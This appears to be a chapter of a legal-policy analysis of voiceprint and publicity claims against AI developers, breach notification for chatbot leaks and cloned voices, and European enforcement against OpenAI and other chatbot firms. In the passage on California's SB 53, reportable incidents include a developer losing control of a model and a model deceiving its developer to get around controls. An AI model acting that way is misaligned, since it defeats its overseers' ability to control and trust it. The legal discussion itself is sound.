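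In Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) against Meta, the claimants argue that the function of data matters, not the name engineers give it. In their view, a speaker embedding or a sequence of acoustic tokens (short codes for pieces of sound) is a voiceprint because it holds what makes a voice distinctive in a form the model can use to reproduce it. Meta's Voicebox model can imitate a voice from a two-second clip. The claimants say it could do this only because it had extracted voiceprints from the people whose voices it was trained on, and that these remain in its parameters. They want the court to order Meta to destroy the models or retrain them without the data.

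They also point out that Meta paid actors such as Judi Dench to use their voices, and they allege that it excluded only Illinois and Texas from a feature that translates videos while keeping the speaker's voice. If Meta excluded those states because of their biometric laws, the laws have already changed a product without any court ruling against a voice model.

The technical argument does not prove all that the claimants need. A model that can imitate a stranger from two seconds of sound must have learned how voices differ in general, but it could have done so without keeping a usable record of the voice of the first-named claimant, the broadcaster Carol Marin. A better test would be whether the model can produce her voice without a clip, for instance from her name or from a transcript of one of her reports. If it can, her lawyers would have evidence that it stored her voice, much as a language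 model can memorize a phone number.

Google (2026) made the opposing case in June, when it asked a court to dismiss *Kogon v. Google*, a suit by musicians over its music generator Lyria. BIPA doesn't define "voiceprint", so Google relies on a legal dictionary and an opinion of the Illinois attorney general, both of which tie the word to identifying a speaker. Google argues that, by the musicians' own account, training involves anonymising the recordings, cutting them up and mixing them together, without ever isolating one singer's voice. Google also notes that it published the weights of a related model, Magenta RealTime, and that the musicians have not found a voiceprint among the model's 800 million parameters.

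That last point is weak because nobody knows how to read a model's weights well enough to rule out that it still holds the information. For the same reason, a few answers that omit a phone number do not prove that a text model has forgotten it. The argument about mixing is better, although it concerns only training.

The case includes a document that matters more for Marian, the privacy notice of ProducerAI, another Google music product. It tells users that the product's models "may extract a biometric voiceprint from your vocal recording". Google answers that this covers recordings users upload and is unrelated to the musicians' training claim. But the fraudster also uploaded a recording. On Google's own description, a voiceprint is therefore far more likely to arise when someone uses a model than when it is trained.

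According to Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, Google has argued that the journalists suing it do not say which of their recordings it trained on. The journalists can hardly know, because developers keep their training data secret. The outcome of many such suits may therefore depend on whether judges let them proceed to the exchange of evidence.

The musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery sued the music generator Suno under BIPA and the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. Sixteen more artists joined on 24 November 2026. A day later, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss in light of a new complaint that had replaced the one Suno was attacking. She has not ruled on whether the claims are sound, although *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) treats the denial as keeping the case alive.

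### What a violation costs

BIPA awards $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are higher. The total depends on how a court counts violations.

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company breaks the law every time it scans a fingerprint without consent. White Castle, a restaurant chain, had warned that this rule could cost it more than $17 billion in claims by about 9,500 workers. In August 2024 the legislature changed the rule so that a person can recover only once if a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from them by the same method.

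Take a voice company that negligently collected 100 samples from each of 10,000 people:

| How violations count | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Every collection | 10,000 × 100 × $1,000 | $1 billion |
| One award per person | 10,000 × $1,000 | $10 million |
| One award per person under each of five subsections | 10,000 × 5 × $1,000 | $50 million |
| The same, if the company was reckless | 10,000 × 5 × $5,000 | $250 million |

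The larger figures in the last two rows come from an argument in the suit against Meta. BIPA has separate rules on retention policies, consent, profiting, disclosure and security, and the claimants want an award under each. They cite *Clay v. Union Pacific*, an April 2026 federal appeals ruling, to support counting this way.

Under the amendment, damages no longer multiply with each sample collected, but they still multiply with the number of people affected, so large consumer products still carry a great deal of risk. A federal judge has certified a class of 1.2 million Alexa users over Amazon's voice recognition feature, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025). At $1,000 each, damages would total $1.2 billion. Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) reports that an Illinois state court has certified a class of Siri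 users, and that Apple put the number of Siri users in the state at 2.6 to 3.9 million. Neither certification means that the company broke the law.

For a single cloned voice, Marian might get only $1,000 or $5,000 under the consent rule, unless she could prove a larger loss. No lawyer would take a case that small on its own, so she would probably have to join a class action.

### Laws that protect a likeness

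Publicity laws cover the use of a recognisable person's name, face or voice without permission. They suit imitation better than biometric consent laws do because they apply regardless of what the software measured. But most of them developed around advertising and entertainment, so they have limits too.

*Lehrman v. Lovo* shows how a consent law can apply to cloned voices. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded scripts for clients they had found online, and say they were told the recordings were for research or internal use. They later discovered that Lovo, a voice-generation company, was selling clones of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims but allowed their claims under the state's civil rights law to proceed. That law prohibits using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written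 consent. The judge accepted that a digital clone can count as the person's voice, but the actors still have to prove the facts they allege.

Tennessee went further with the ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024. It protects both a person's actual voice and simulations of it, and it covers companies that offer a tool whose primary purpose is producing people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. A company that sells a general voice-cloning service would argue that its primary purpose is something else, such as audiobooks or dubbing.

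In the US Congress, the NO FAKES bill, which members of both houses reintroduced in April 2025, would create a federal right against realistic digital replicas. People could demand that platforms take a replica down, and the bill, like Tennessee's law, would cover products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas. Denmark's government proposed adding a similar right to its copyright act. Its 2025 draft would protect everyone, famous or not, against realistic imitations of their appearance or voice until 50 years after their death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The proposed starting date was 31 March 2026.

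| Law or proposal | Use of the voice that it targets | The call to Marian's father |
|---|---|---|
| New York's civil rights law | Advertising or trade | Doubtful |
| ELVIS Act | Mainly commercial use and making a voice available to the public | Doubtful for the caller; the tool only if unauthorised cloning is its main purpose |
| NO FAKES bill | Making a replica available to the public | Probably not, except through the rule on tools |
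| Danish draft | Making an imitation available to the public | Probably not |

Laws written for fake songs and advertisements can fail to cover the most common way of using a cloned voice to steal, a phone call to one person, because such a call is not publication.

Illinois's publicity law has a similar gap. It requires a commercial purpose, and Google cites appeals rulings to argue that the person's identity must help to sell something. The cloning service did not use Marian's name or voice to attract customers. An amendment in force since 2025 also protects against unauthorised digital replicas. The journalists are relying on it against Meta, but it too was written with recordings and audiovisual works in mind.

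Developers also argue that federal copyright law displaces these claims when they concern recordings. A court in California was not persuaded in the case of David Greene, a radio presenter who says that Google's NotebookLM copies his voice. It sent the case back to state court because his claims rest on his personal attributes, according to *BSF Team Secures Early Victory for David Greene in AI Voice Lawsuit*, by his lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner.

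### Who could be sued over the phone call

The fraudster is the obvious defendant. Marian's father could sue him for the €9,000 without any law on biometrics or likeness, and the police could charge him with fraud. But he would be hard to find, and the cloning service's account and payment records may be the best lead.

In Chicago, Marian's own claim would be that the service took her voiceprint without written consent. She would need evidence that its software produces an embedding or something equivalent, that this could identify her, and that enough of the conduct took place in Illinois for the state's law to apply. Google says a company must take an active step to collect an identifier before the consent rule applies. Computing an embedding from an uploaded clip would seem to be such a step, even if a customer asked for it.

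The definition matters less in Cork, because the clip is personal data about Marian whether or not it becomes biometric data, and the service needs a lawful basis for using it. Article 9 would probably not apply, because the service's purpose is to imitate her, not to identify her. She could complain to the Irish authority or claim compensation for her own distress, but the service might respond that the customer was the controller.

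A company that trained the underlying model but does not run the service is a less likely defendant. Marian could sue it over training only if its training data included her podcast.

Her father lost the money, but the cloned voice was not his, so he has no claim under BIPA or the publicity laws. He would have to persuade a court that the cloning service owed a duty of care to the people its customers might deceive.

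The service could have prevented the loss cheaply by asking the speaker to read out a random sentence and comparing that recording with the uploaded clip before making a clone. The fraudster would have failed this check unless he had already cloned Marian's voice elsewhere. When Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025, it found that four had no technical means of making sure that the speaker had agreed.

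But that comparison has to identify a speaker, so it legally creates a voiceprint. The person reading the sentence can consent to it, but Marian, whose podcast is used in the comparison, has not. Under BIPA, the service might owe her damages for the check that protected her. Illinois could solve this with a narrow exemption for comparisons that a company makes only to verify consent and deletes immediately.

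## Breach notification when a model leaks data or imitates someone

Nobody warned Marian that a chatbot was giving out her mobile number, or warned her father that a stranger could call him using an imitation of her voice. Breach notification laws are meant to provide such warnings, and regulators in Italy and South Korea have used them against OpenAI. But these laws apply only when security fails, and the tools that harmed Marian mostly worked as their makers intended.

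### The legal test and the purpose of a notice

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security" that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. The definition covers data that an organisation transmits, stores or otherwise processes. Someone who claims that a breach has happened must therefore show that the organisation handled personal data, that its security failed, and that the failure led to one of these outcomes. The theft of a customer database meets all three conditions. A company that deliberately sells its customer list may break the law, but the sale is not a personal data breach because the company's security has not failed.

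The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) explain that a personal data breach is only one type of security incident. They also say that a breach can occur without an outside attacker, because a company's own processing can violate security principles.

Once a controller knows of a breach, it must notify the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. It must record every breach, including those it need not report. The maximum fine for failing to notify is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

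Breach notices are meant to let people protect themselves, so they are most useful when the company knows whom to warn and those people can still act.

American state breach notification laws typically cover a list of data types. California's and Illinois's lists include a name combined with a social security number, a driver's licence number, medical information, or a card number with the code needed to use it. If a company loses data that is not on the list, such as a name with a phone number in either of these states, it has no duty to notify, however much harm follows.

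Canada's PIPEDA has no such list. It requires notice when a breach creates a real risk of significant harm. Its definition of a breach includes disclosure that results from a failure to establish safeguards, which the GDPR's definition does not explicitly mention.

### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a fault in an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch account data from a temporary store. Many users' requests shared the same connections. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request could pick it up. This usually produced an error message, but if the leftover data matched the expected type, the user received information about a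 stranger. OpenAI had changed its server that night, which caused a surge in cancelled requests.

Users may also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. For 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, the fault may have revealed their name, email address, payment address, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their card. It never revealed full card numbers. OpenAI believed that extremely few people actually had their data seen by someone else.

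The OpenAI leak easily fits the European definition of a breach, because OpenAI held the data, the mechanism that should have kept accounts separate failed, and users saw other people's information. It fits the American lists of covered data poorly, because the last four digits of a card do not count as a card number. A leaked chat title might count if it revealed a named person's illness, but otherwise many state laws would not have required a notice.

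### The findings in Italy and South Korea

OpenAI reported the fault to Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 23 March, within 72 hours, and wrote to the affected users the next day. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that fined OpenAI €15 million, found that the company had notified the wrong authority. The one-stop-shop did not apply because OpenAI's Irish subsidiary did not yet exist. The Garante held that OpenAI should have notified every authority whose residents the fault affected, including the Garante, since 440 of the affected users were in Italy.

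OpenAI argued that it had assumed in good faith that Ireland would pass the information on. It was also about to set up the Irish company. The rule on where to report was less settled then than it is now. According to Digital Policy Alert, the EDPB adopted its clarification on 28 March 2023, eight days after the fault, that companies without an EU establishment must notify each affected authority.

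The Garante treated the failure to notify as minor because the data were ordinary, few people were affected, and OpenAI had fixed the fault quickly and given some notice of the breach. The Garante set the fine for this violation at €320,000, about 2% of the total.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) later annulled the whole decision, holding that the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had failed to notify, and another authority may never do so. The lawyers Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt that Ireland can judge a violation completed before OpenAI had an establishment there, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026).

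According to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) imposed a penalty of 3.6 million won, roughly €2,500, on OpenAI for not reporting a bug within 24 hours, as Korean law required. The bug had affected 687 Korean users. The PIPC did not penalise OpenAI for poor security. Its technical experts concluded that the bug had been unknown and that OpenAI had not neglected the precautions generally expected.

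A company can therefore have a duty to report a breach that was not its fault, so a language model developer could not avoid the duty just by showing that its safeguards were as good as anyone's.

### Shared conversations in search results

In July 2025, the magazine Fast Company reported that Google's search results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations. Users had created links to these chats and ticked a box that let search engines find them. Some of the chats described illnesses or family troubles. OpenAI quickly removed the option and conceded that it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. In August, Forbes found that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok. Users had pressed a share button, but xAI had not warned them that this would make the page searchable.

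OpenAI clearly held the conversations, and strangers read them. But it is doubtful that OpenAI's security failed, because the user had made the page public and no one got past an access control. If the box was confusing, the better complaint is that OpenAI designed the feature badly or did not inform people properly, which are separate violations of the GDPR.

The Grok conversations come closer to a breach. Someone who creates a link to send to a friend has arguably authorised that friend, but not everyone who uses Google, to read the chat. xAI also did not instruct search engines to leave the pages out of their results, which a lawyer could describe as a missing security measure.

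A Korean case partly supports this view. The PIPC found a data leak after an SK Telecom contractor left an event website's administrator page open to search engines for about six weeks. The page exposed the names and mobile numbers of 1,140 people, and SK Telecom failed to notify them or report the leak within 24 hours. But nobody had meant the administrator page to be public, whereas a share button exists to let others see something.

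People mentioned in a shared chat had no say in whether it was shared. A patient might paste an email from Marian into ChatGPT, ask for help with a reply and then share the conversation. The patient published the email, but Marian did not authorise it.

A notice would have been useful in both cases, whether or not the law required it. The companies could contact the account holders, who could then delete the link before more people found it.

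### A memorized phone number

The best argument that Marian's leaked number is a breach starts with the wide wording of Article 4(12). Even if Hamburg's authority is right that a model's weights contain no personal data, the chatbot's answer contains her number, and the company running the chatbot generates and transmits that answer.

Security under the GDPR also covers more than keeping intruders out. Article 5(1)(f) requires protection against unauthorised or unlawful processing as well as accidental loss. On this argument, a developer's refusal training and output filters are security measures, and when they fail, a stranger receives a private number without authorisation. ChatGPT users likewise received strangers' account details in March 2023, when there was also no attacker and the users had done nothing unusual.

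A developer would reply that the two cases differ. ChatGPT's account system had a rule that each user should see only their own data, and the fault broke it. A language model has no comparable rule about who may learn which facts. If every unlawful disclosure counted as a breach, the words "breach of security" would add nothing to the definition. The developer could also point out that Marian had published the number herself.

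I find the reply persuasive for an ordinary detail from the web, but weaker in two situations. In the first, Marian has asked the developer to block her number, the developer has agreed, and the filter then fails. The developer now has a definite rule that nobody should receive the number, and the specific measure meant to enforce it did not work. In the second, the model memorized her number from another user's private chat, which the developer had used for training. If the model leaks that chat to a stranger, the leak is hard to distinguish from the fault of March 2023.

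If a breach requires a safeguard to fail, a developer that never built a filter might be better off than one whose filter missed a phone number. PIPEDA avoids this by also counting a failure to establish safeguards, so Marian would have a better case in Toronto. She would still need to show a real risk of significant harm, which is difficult for a phone number alone unless, for instance, she is hiding from a violent former partner.

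Even if the leak is a breach, it is unclear what the developer should do about it. The EDPB considers a company aware of a breach once an outsider shows it evidence of an unauthorised disclosure, so a screenshot from Marian could start the 72 hours. But she would then be telling the developer about the leak, when the developer is supposed to tell her. If nobody reports a leak, the developer may not know that an answer contained a real person's number. And if one answer in a million leaked something, a service that gave a billion answers a day would have 1,000 possible breaches to assess daily.

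The duty to keep records might be more useful than the notices. If a developer had to log each confirmed leak, an authority could inspect the logs for evidence, including evidence of whether the developer's filters worked.

### A voice cloned from a public recording

The cloning service processed personal data when it made new speech from the clip of Marian's podcast. But it was producing the imitation its customer had ordered. Its security did not fail, and it did not lose the recording or reveal anything secret.

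Even if cloning Marian's voice was unlawful, it was not necessarily a breach. Article 4(12) does not list unlawful processing among the results of a breach, and the EDPB's guidelines say that a breach is a type of security incident. Her lawyer might still argue that it was a breach by citing an earlier passage in the guidelines, which describes unlawful processing as including any processing that violates the GDPR.

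The GDPR treats impersonation as a possible consequence of a breach, and the EDPB lists identity theft and fraud among the harms. If a hacker had stolen voice messages from Marian's practice in Cork and cloned a patient's voice from them, the theft would be the breach, and Marian would have to report it. The patient could then warn their family about suspicious calls.

For the same reason, a sexual deepfake made from a public portrait is not a breach. The invented conviction is also not an "alteration" of personal data in the usual sense, because nobody changed a correct record held by the developer.

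| Event | Does the company process personal data? | Did its security fail? | Was there an unauthorised disclosure or loss? | Is it on a typical American list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault shows one user another's data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not, for the data exposed in 2023 |
| Search engines index shared chats | Yes | Disputed | Disputed, since the user shared the chat | Only if the chat contains listed data |
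| Model gives out a memorized phone number | Yes, in the answer; disputed for the weights | Disputed | Probably | No |
| Service clones a voice from a public clip | Yes | No | No | No |

### Extending notification to leaks and imitations

Dropping the requirement of a security failure could bring details a model has memorized under breach notification law, and American health privacy rules have moved in this direction. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission amended its Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers health apps and similar services outside HIPAA. A breach under the rule now includes any disclosure the person did not authorize, even a deliberate one by the company. The Commission had already applied this reading to GoodRx, a prescription discount service that shared users' health information with advertisers.

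The same approach would remove the main obstacle in Marian's case, although the rule was not written for language models. Two of the five commissioners voted against the amendments, arguing that they exceeded the authority Congress had given the agency. Any regulator that tried to extend a breach law to chatbots without new legislation would probably face a similar objection.

Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued in 2018 that the law could classify some models as personal data if attackers can recover information about people from them. A company that lost control of such a model's weights could then have to report a breach, as if someone had stolen a database. This would cover the theft of a model better than it would cover ordinary chatbot answers. The company also wouldn't know whom to notify, because it cannot list the people whose details the weights might reveal. The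 GDPR permits a public announcement when individual notices would take disproportionate effort, but an announcement that a model may have memorized something about almost anyone would help few people.

In their 2022 book *Breached!*, Solove and Hartzog criticize the law's reliance on notification, arguing that lawmakers concentrate too much on what happens after a breach and too little on the conditions that cause it. Their criticism applies strongly to memorized numbers, since filtering the training data would protect Marian better than a notification letter. It is weaker for indexed chats, where a quick warning lets people remove the page.

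For imitations, legislators have mostly turned to consent rules, removal duties and bans. A duty to notify would be hard to design, because a cloning service would need to compare each clip with known voices to find out whom to warn. YouTube offers a voluntary version for faces. Since October 2025, creators in its partner programme have been able to register their face and see videos that may contain an AI-made likeness of them. They have to hand over biometric data to receive these alerts, which come only after someone has uploaded a video. Such a system would not have warned Marian's father, because the fraudster played the cloned voice only to him.

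### The proposed European threshold

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would reduce the number of breaches that companies must report. Companies would notify authorities only of breaches likely to result in a high risk to people (LexBlog, 2025). They would have 96 hours instead of 72, and would eventually report through a single EU platform. The EDPB and the EDPS supported the higher threshold and longer deadline as a way to reduce paperwork.

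OpenAI rated the risk to its users from the March 2023 fault as low, so under the proposal it would probably have had no duty to tell any European authority. The proposal would also set the same threshold for telling the authority as for telling the people affected. At present, an authority can learn of a less serious breach and decide that the company has underestimated it. If companies report only the breaches they consider high-risk, authorities will have fewer chances to correct a company's assessment.

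The GDPR's present notification threshold and 72-hour deadline apply until a final text of the Digital Omnibus takes effect. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* describes the proposal as awaiting a decision in the European Parliament's committees after amendments in July 2026. The member states' October position includes a new approach to reporting data incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

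### Laws on reporting AI incidents

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". The laws define these incidents in terms of much larger harms than those that breach laws miss.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

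- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

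A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with making a biological weapon.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The state amended the act in 2026 to bring it close to California's, including in how it defines an incident.

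Neither law would cover the ChatGPT fault, the indexed chats, the phone number or the cloned voice. In the first three, strangers saw private information, but nobody died and no model escaped control. The voice fraud cost €9,000. Both laws apply only to models trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power, which would also exclude many voice-cloning services.

| Rule | Typical trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
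|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Security failure that exposes personal data | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for individuals | The authority, and individuals if the risk is high |
| PIPEDA | Failure or lack of safeguards, with a real risk of significant harm | As soon as feasible | The commissioner and individuals |
| SB 53 | Deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | State officials |
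| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | State officials |

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering Marian's problems. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include those that lead to an infringement of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, one of which is data protection. The act's accompanying code of practice gives developers 15 days to report such an infringement. A model that gave out thousands of people's private details could plausibly qualify without proof that security had failed, although one phone number would hardly be serious enough. But the act would not require the developer to tell Marian.

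## What regulators have been able to enforce against developers

Most of Marian's options under European or Canadian data protection law end with a complaint to a regulator. The complaint does little for her unless the regulator can make a developer change its product. Italy tested that power in a case against OpenAI that lasted almost three years and ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

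### The Italian ban and the fine

The Garante opened the case on its own initiative after press reports about the ChatGPT fault of 20 March 2023. On 30 March, it issued an emergency order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there, and Italy became the first Western country to block the chatbot, according to Fortune (2025).

On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and set conditions, including an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a privacy notice within weeks, let people opt out of training and introduced an age check. ChatGPT was available in Italy again by the end of April. The Garante had not yet proved any violation, but OpenAI couldn't serve Italian users until it satisfied the regulator.

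The investigation of ChatGPT's launch went much more slowly. The Garante sent further questions in October 2023, opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024 and heard OpenAI's defence that April. It adopted its decision on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the ban, and found five violations:

- OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 fault.
- It had not identified a lawful basis for training its models before it began.
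- It had not informed people properly about what it did with their data.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not run the information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. None of the five violations concerned a false statement about a person or a detail the model had memorized.

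OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision.

### Why the case had to move to Ireland

Without the one-stop-shop rule, a company that serves all of Europe could face 30 national authorities and 30 different decisions about the same product. Under the rule, the lead authority investigates and sends the others a draft decision. If they object and the lead authority disagrees, the EDPB settles the dispute. In a 2021 case about WhatsApp's privacy notices, other authorities objected to Ireland's draft, and the EDPB required a significantly higher fine. Ireland then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

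OpenAI had no establishment in Europe when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault, but a registered company counts as an establishment under the GDPR only if it carries on real activity through stable arrangements. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had opened formal proceedings.

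The GDPR has no explicit rule for ongoing cases when a company creates its main European establishment. The Tribunale di Roma relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, the authority handling the case must transfer it to the new lead authority unless it has already made a final decision. The opinion is not binding law, but Judge Damiana Colla treated it as authoritative guidance. Since the Garante had not made a final decision by 15 February 2024, she held that it should have sent the case to the Irish authority.

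The Garante had tried to avoid this result by dividing the case. It sent Ireland the evidence on continuing violations and kept the violations it considered complete, such as the failure to notify it of the fault within 72 hours. Colla found no legal basis for the distinction. The EDPB wrote that its opinion "mainly" concerns continuing violations, which in her view does not exclude completed ones. A court that had to sort violations this way would also have to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority could act. She added that other European authorities investigating OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

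The GDPR's one-stop-shop has exceptions. A national authority can handle a case that affects people only in its own country, or one that the lead authority declines to take. It can also adopt urgent measures for up to three months. Colla found that no exception applied to the fine. But the Garante could still use the urgent procedure to block a chatbot, even if its developer has an Irish establishment. In this case, ChatGPT had changed because of the ban rather than the fine.

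### What the judgment left undecided

Colla decided only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training, informed people adequately or should have notified the Garante. She also did not consider whether the fine was too high. WSGR, OpenAI's law firm, could fairly call the judgment a victory, but Colla did not find that OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

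The Garante could appeal to the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's supreme court. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* listed nothing after the annulment in late November 2026, but it could have missed an appeal. No Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch appears to have followed the annulment.

Christakis and Monga doubt that Ireland can judge the failure to notify. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), they argue that the ruling may leave nobody able to judge any part of the launch. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI's conduct in 2022 and early 2023 took place before it was established in Ireland. The court took the case away from Italy but did not explain how Ireland could acquire it. They think the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

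Under the EDPB's opinion, a transferred case continues before the new lead authority, in cooperation with the others, which suggests that Ireland takes over whatever was pending. The EDPB chose the final decision as the cut-off for transfers partly to reduce the risk that no authority would consider itself responsible. Whether this works for a violation that was already over will remain uncertain until Ireland tries to punish one or a higher court decides.

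The ruling gives foreign developers a way to disrupt national cases. Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set up an EU establishment and had it recognised a month before one authority imposed a fine, then under the court's reasoning that fine would be invalid and the other authorities would lose their pending cases.

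A company that does this still comes under a lead authority that can fine it for later violations. National authorities can also protect their cases by reaching a final decision sooner. The Garante had ten and a half months between the ChatGPT ban and the Irish recognition, and under the court's reasoning, a final decision in that time would have avoided this objection.

### One fine and no survivors

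The full title of the Cross-Border Data Forum's article describes European enforcement as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". The article itself makes the narrower claim that the OpenAI decision was Europe's only final enforcement action on the launch period of generative AI. The narrower claim is accurate for ChatGPT, but the title is wrong about generative AI in general, because the Garante has fined at least two other chatbot companies.

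In February 2023, almost two months before it blocked ChatGPT, the Garante blocked Replika, an app from the American company Luka. Replika's users create a virtual friend that can act as a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. According to the Garante, Luka had not identified a lawful basis for its processing at the time of the block, and its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka said it excluded minors but had no way of checking users' ages, and the Garante considered the age check it added later still deficient.

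Luka has challenged the fine, and a court may still annul it. The Garante's website marked the challenge as pending in May 2026, and Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, still listed the full €5 million in June. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. That investigation bears more directly on what a model retains about people, but the Garante does not appear to have announced a result.

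The other company is Character Technologies, whose service Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In July 2026 the Garante fined it €158,000, about 1% of the OpenAI fine. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the company informed users poorly and was late in completing its risk assessment and appointing an EU representative. Only companies without an EU establishment need such a representative, which suggests that the Garante could act alone.

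Besides the €158,000 fine, the Garante ordered Character Technologies to improve its age checks, make minors' accounts private by default, and fix the waiting period meant to stop blocked minors from immediately registering again. These orders probably matter more to users than the fine. The company had 120 days to report what it had done to comply.

All three Italian fines mainly concerned lawful basis, notices, age checks and compliance documents. An authority can check most of these by reading a company's records and testing its sign-up page. To decide whether a model has memorized Marian's number, the authority would need access to the model and a way to measure extraction that a court would accept.

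### The DeepSeek block

The Garante acted fastest against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, it asked the company what personal data its chatbot collected and on what legal basis. The next day the app was missing from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, as Reuters' *Italy’s regulator blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek on data protection* reported. DeepSeek replied on 30 January that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, according to Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The Garante prohibited the company from processing Italian users' data the same day.

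DeepSeek's legal argument was weak because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* explains that the prohibition lasts until DeepSeek fixes the problems the Garante finds. In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum cited the prohibition as a continuing ban that had effectively excluded DeepSeek from the Italian market.

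The Garante's order against DeepSeek did not fully cut off access in Italy. Some months later, Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who already had the app could still use it and that the website still worked. The Garante had written to an association of internet providers but could not require them to block the site. Italian law lets authorities order such blocks for pirated films and illegal gambling, but not for breaches of data protection law. The Garante told Longo that its measures are impossible to enforce without this power.

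OpenAI changed ChatGPT because it wanted to keep its Italian users. An order has much less effect on a company that has no European office and cares little about losing the market. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, and an order about its chatbot does not remove the copies other people have downloaded.

### The record so far

The table measures the time from a regulator's first public step to its main decision or agreement. It leaves out investigations that have produced neither, such as the Irish inquiry into Grok's images.

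| Authority and target | Harm or violation alleged | Months taken | Result | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, OpenAI | No lawful basis for training, poor notices, no age checks, unreported fault | Less than 1 for changes to ChatGPT; 19 for the fine | Temporary ban, then €15 million fine | Court annulled the fine in March 2026; the changes came first |
| Italy, Luka | No lawful basis, poor notices, no age checks | 26 | Block, then €5 million fine | Challenge pending in May 2026 |
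| Italy, DeepSeek | Missing information about its use of personal data | 2 days | Ban on processing Italian users' data | Described as continuing in March 2026; only partly effective |
| Italy, Character Technologies | Poor notices, late risk assessment, weak protection of minors | 20 | €158,000 fine and orders | No court challenge reported |
| Ireland, X | Training Grok on Europeans' public posts | About 1 | Undertaking to stop | Permanent since September 2024 |
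| Ireland, Meta | Training on public Facebook and Instagram posts | Under 1 for the pause | Pause of almost a year, then changes | Training resumed in May 2025 |
| Canada and three provinces, OpenAI | Collection without valid consent, inaccurate answers | 37 | Findings and commitments | Consent issue conditionally resolved federally, unresolved in the provinces |
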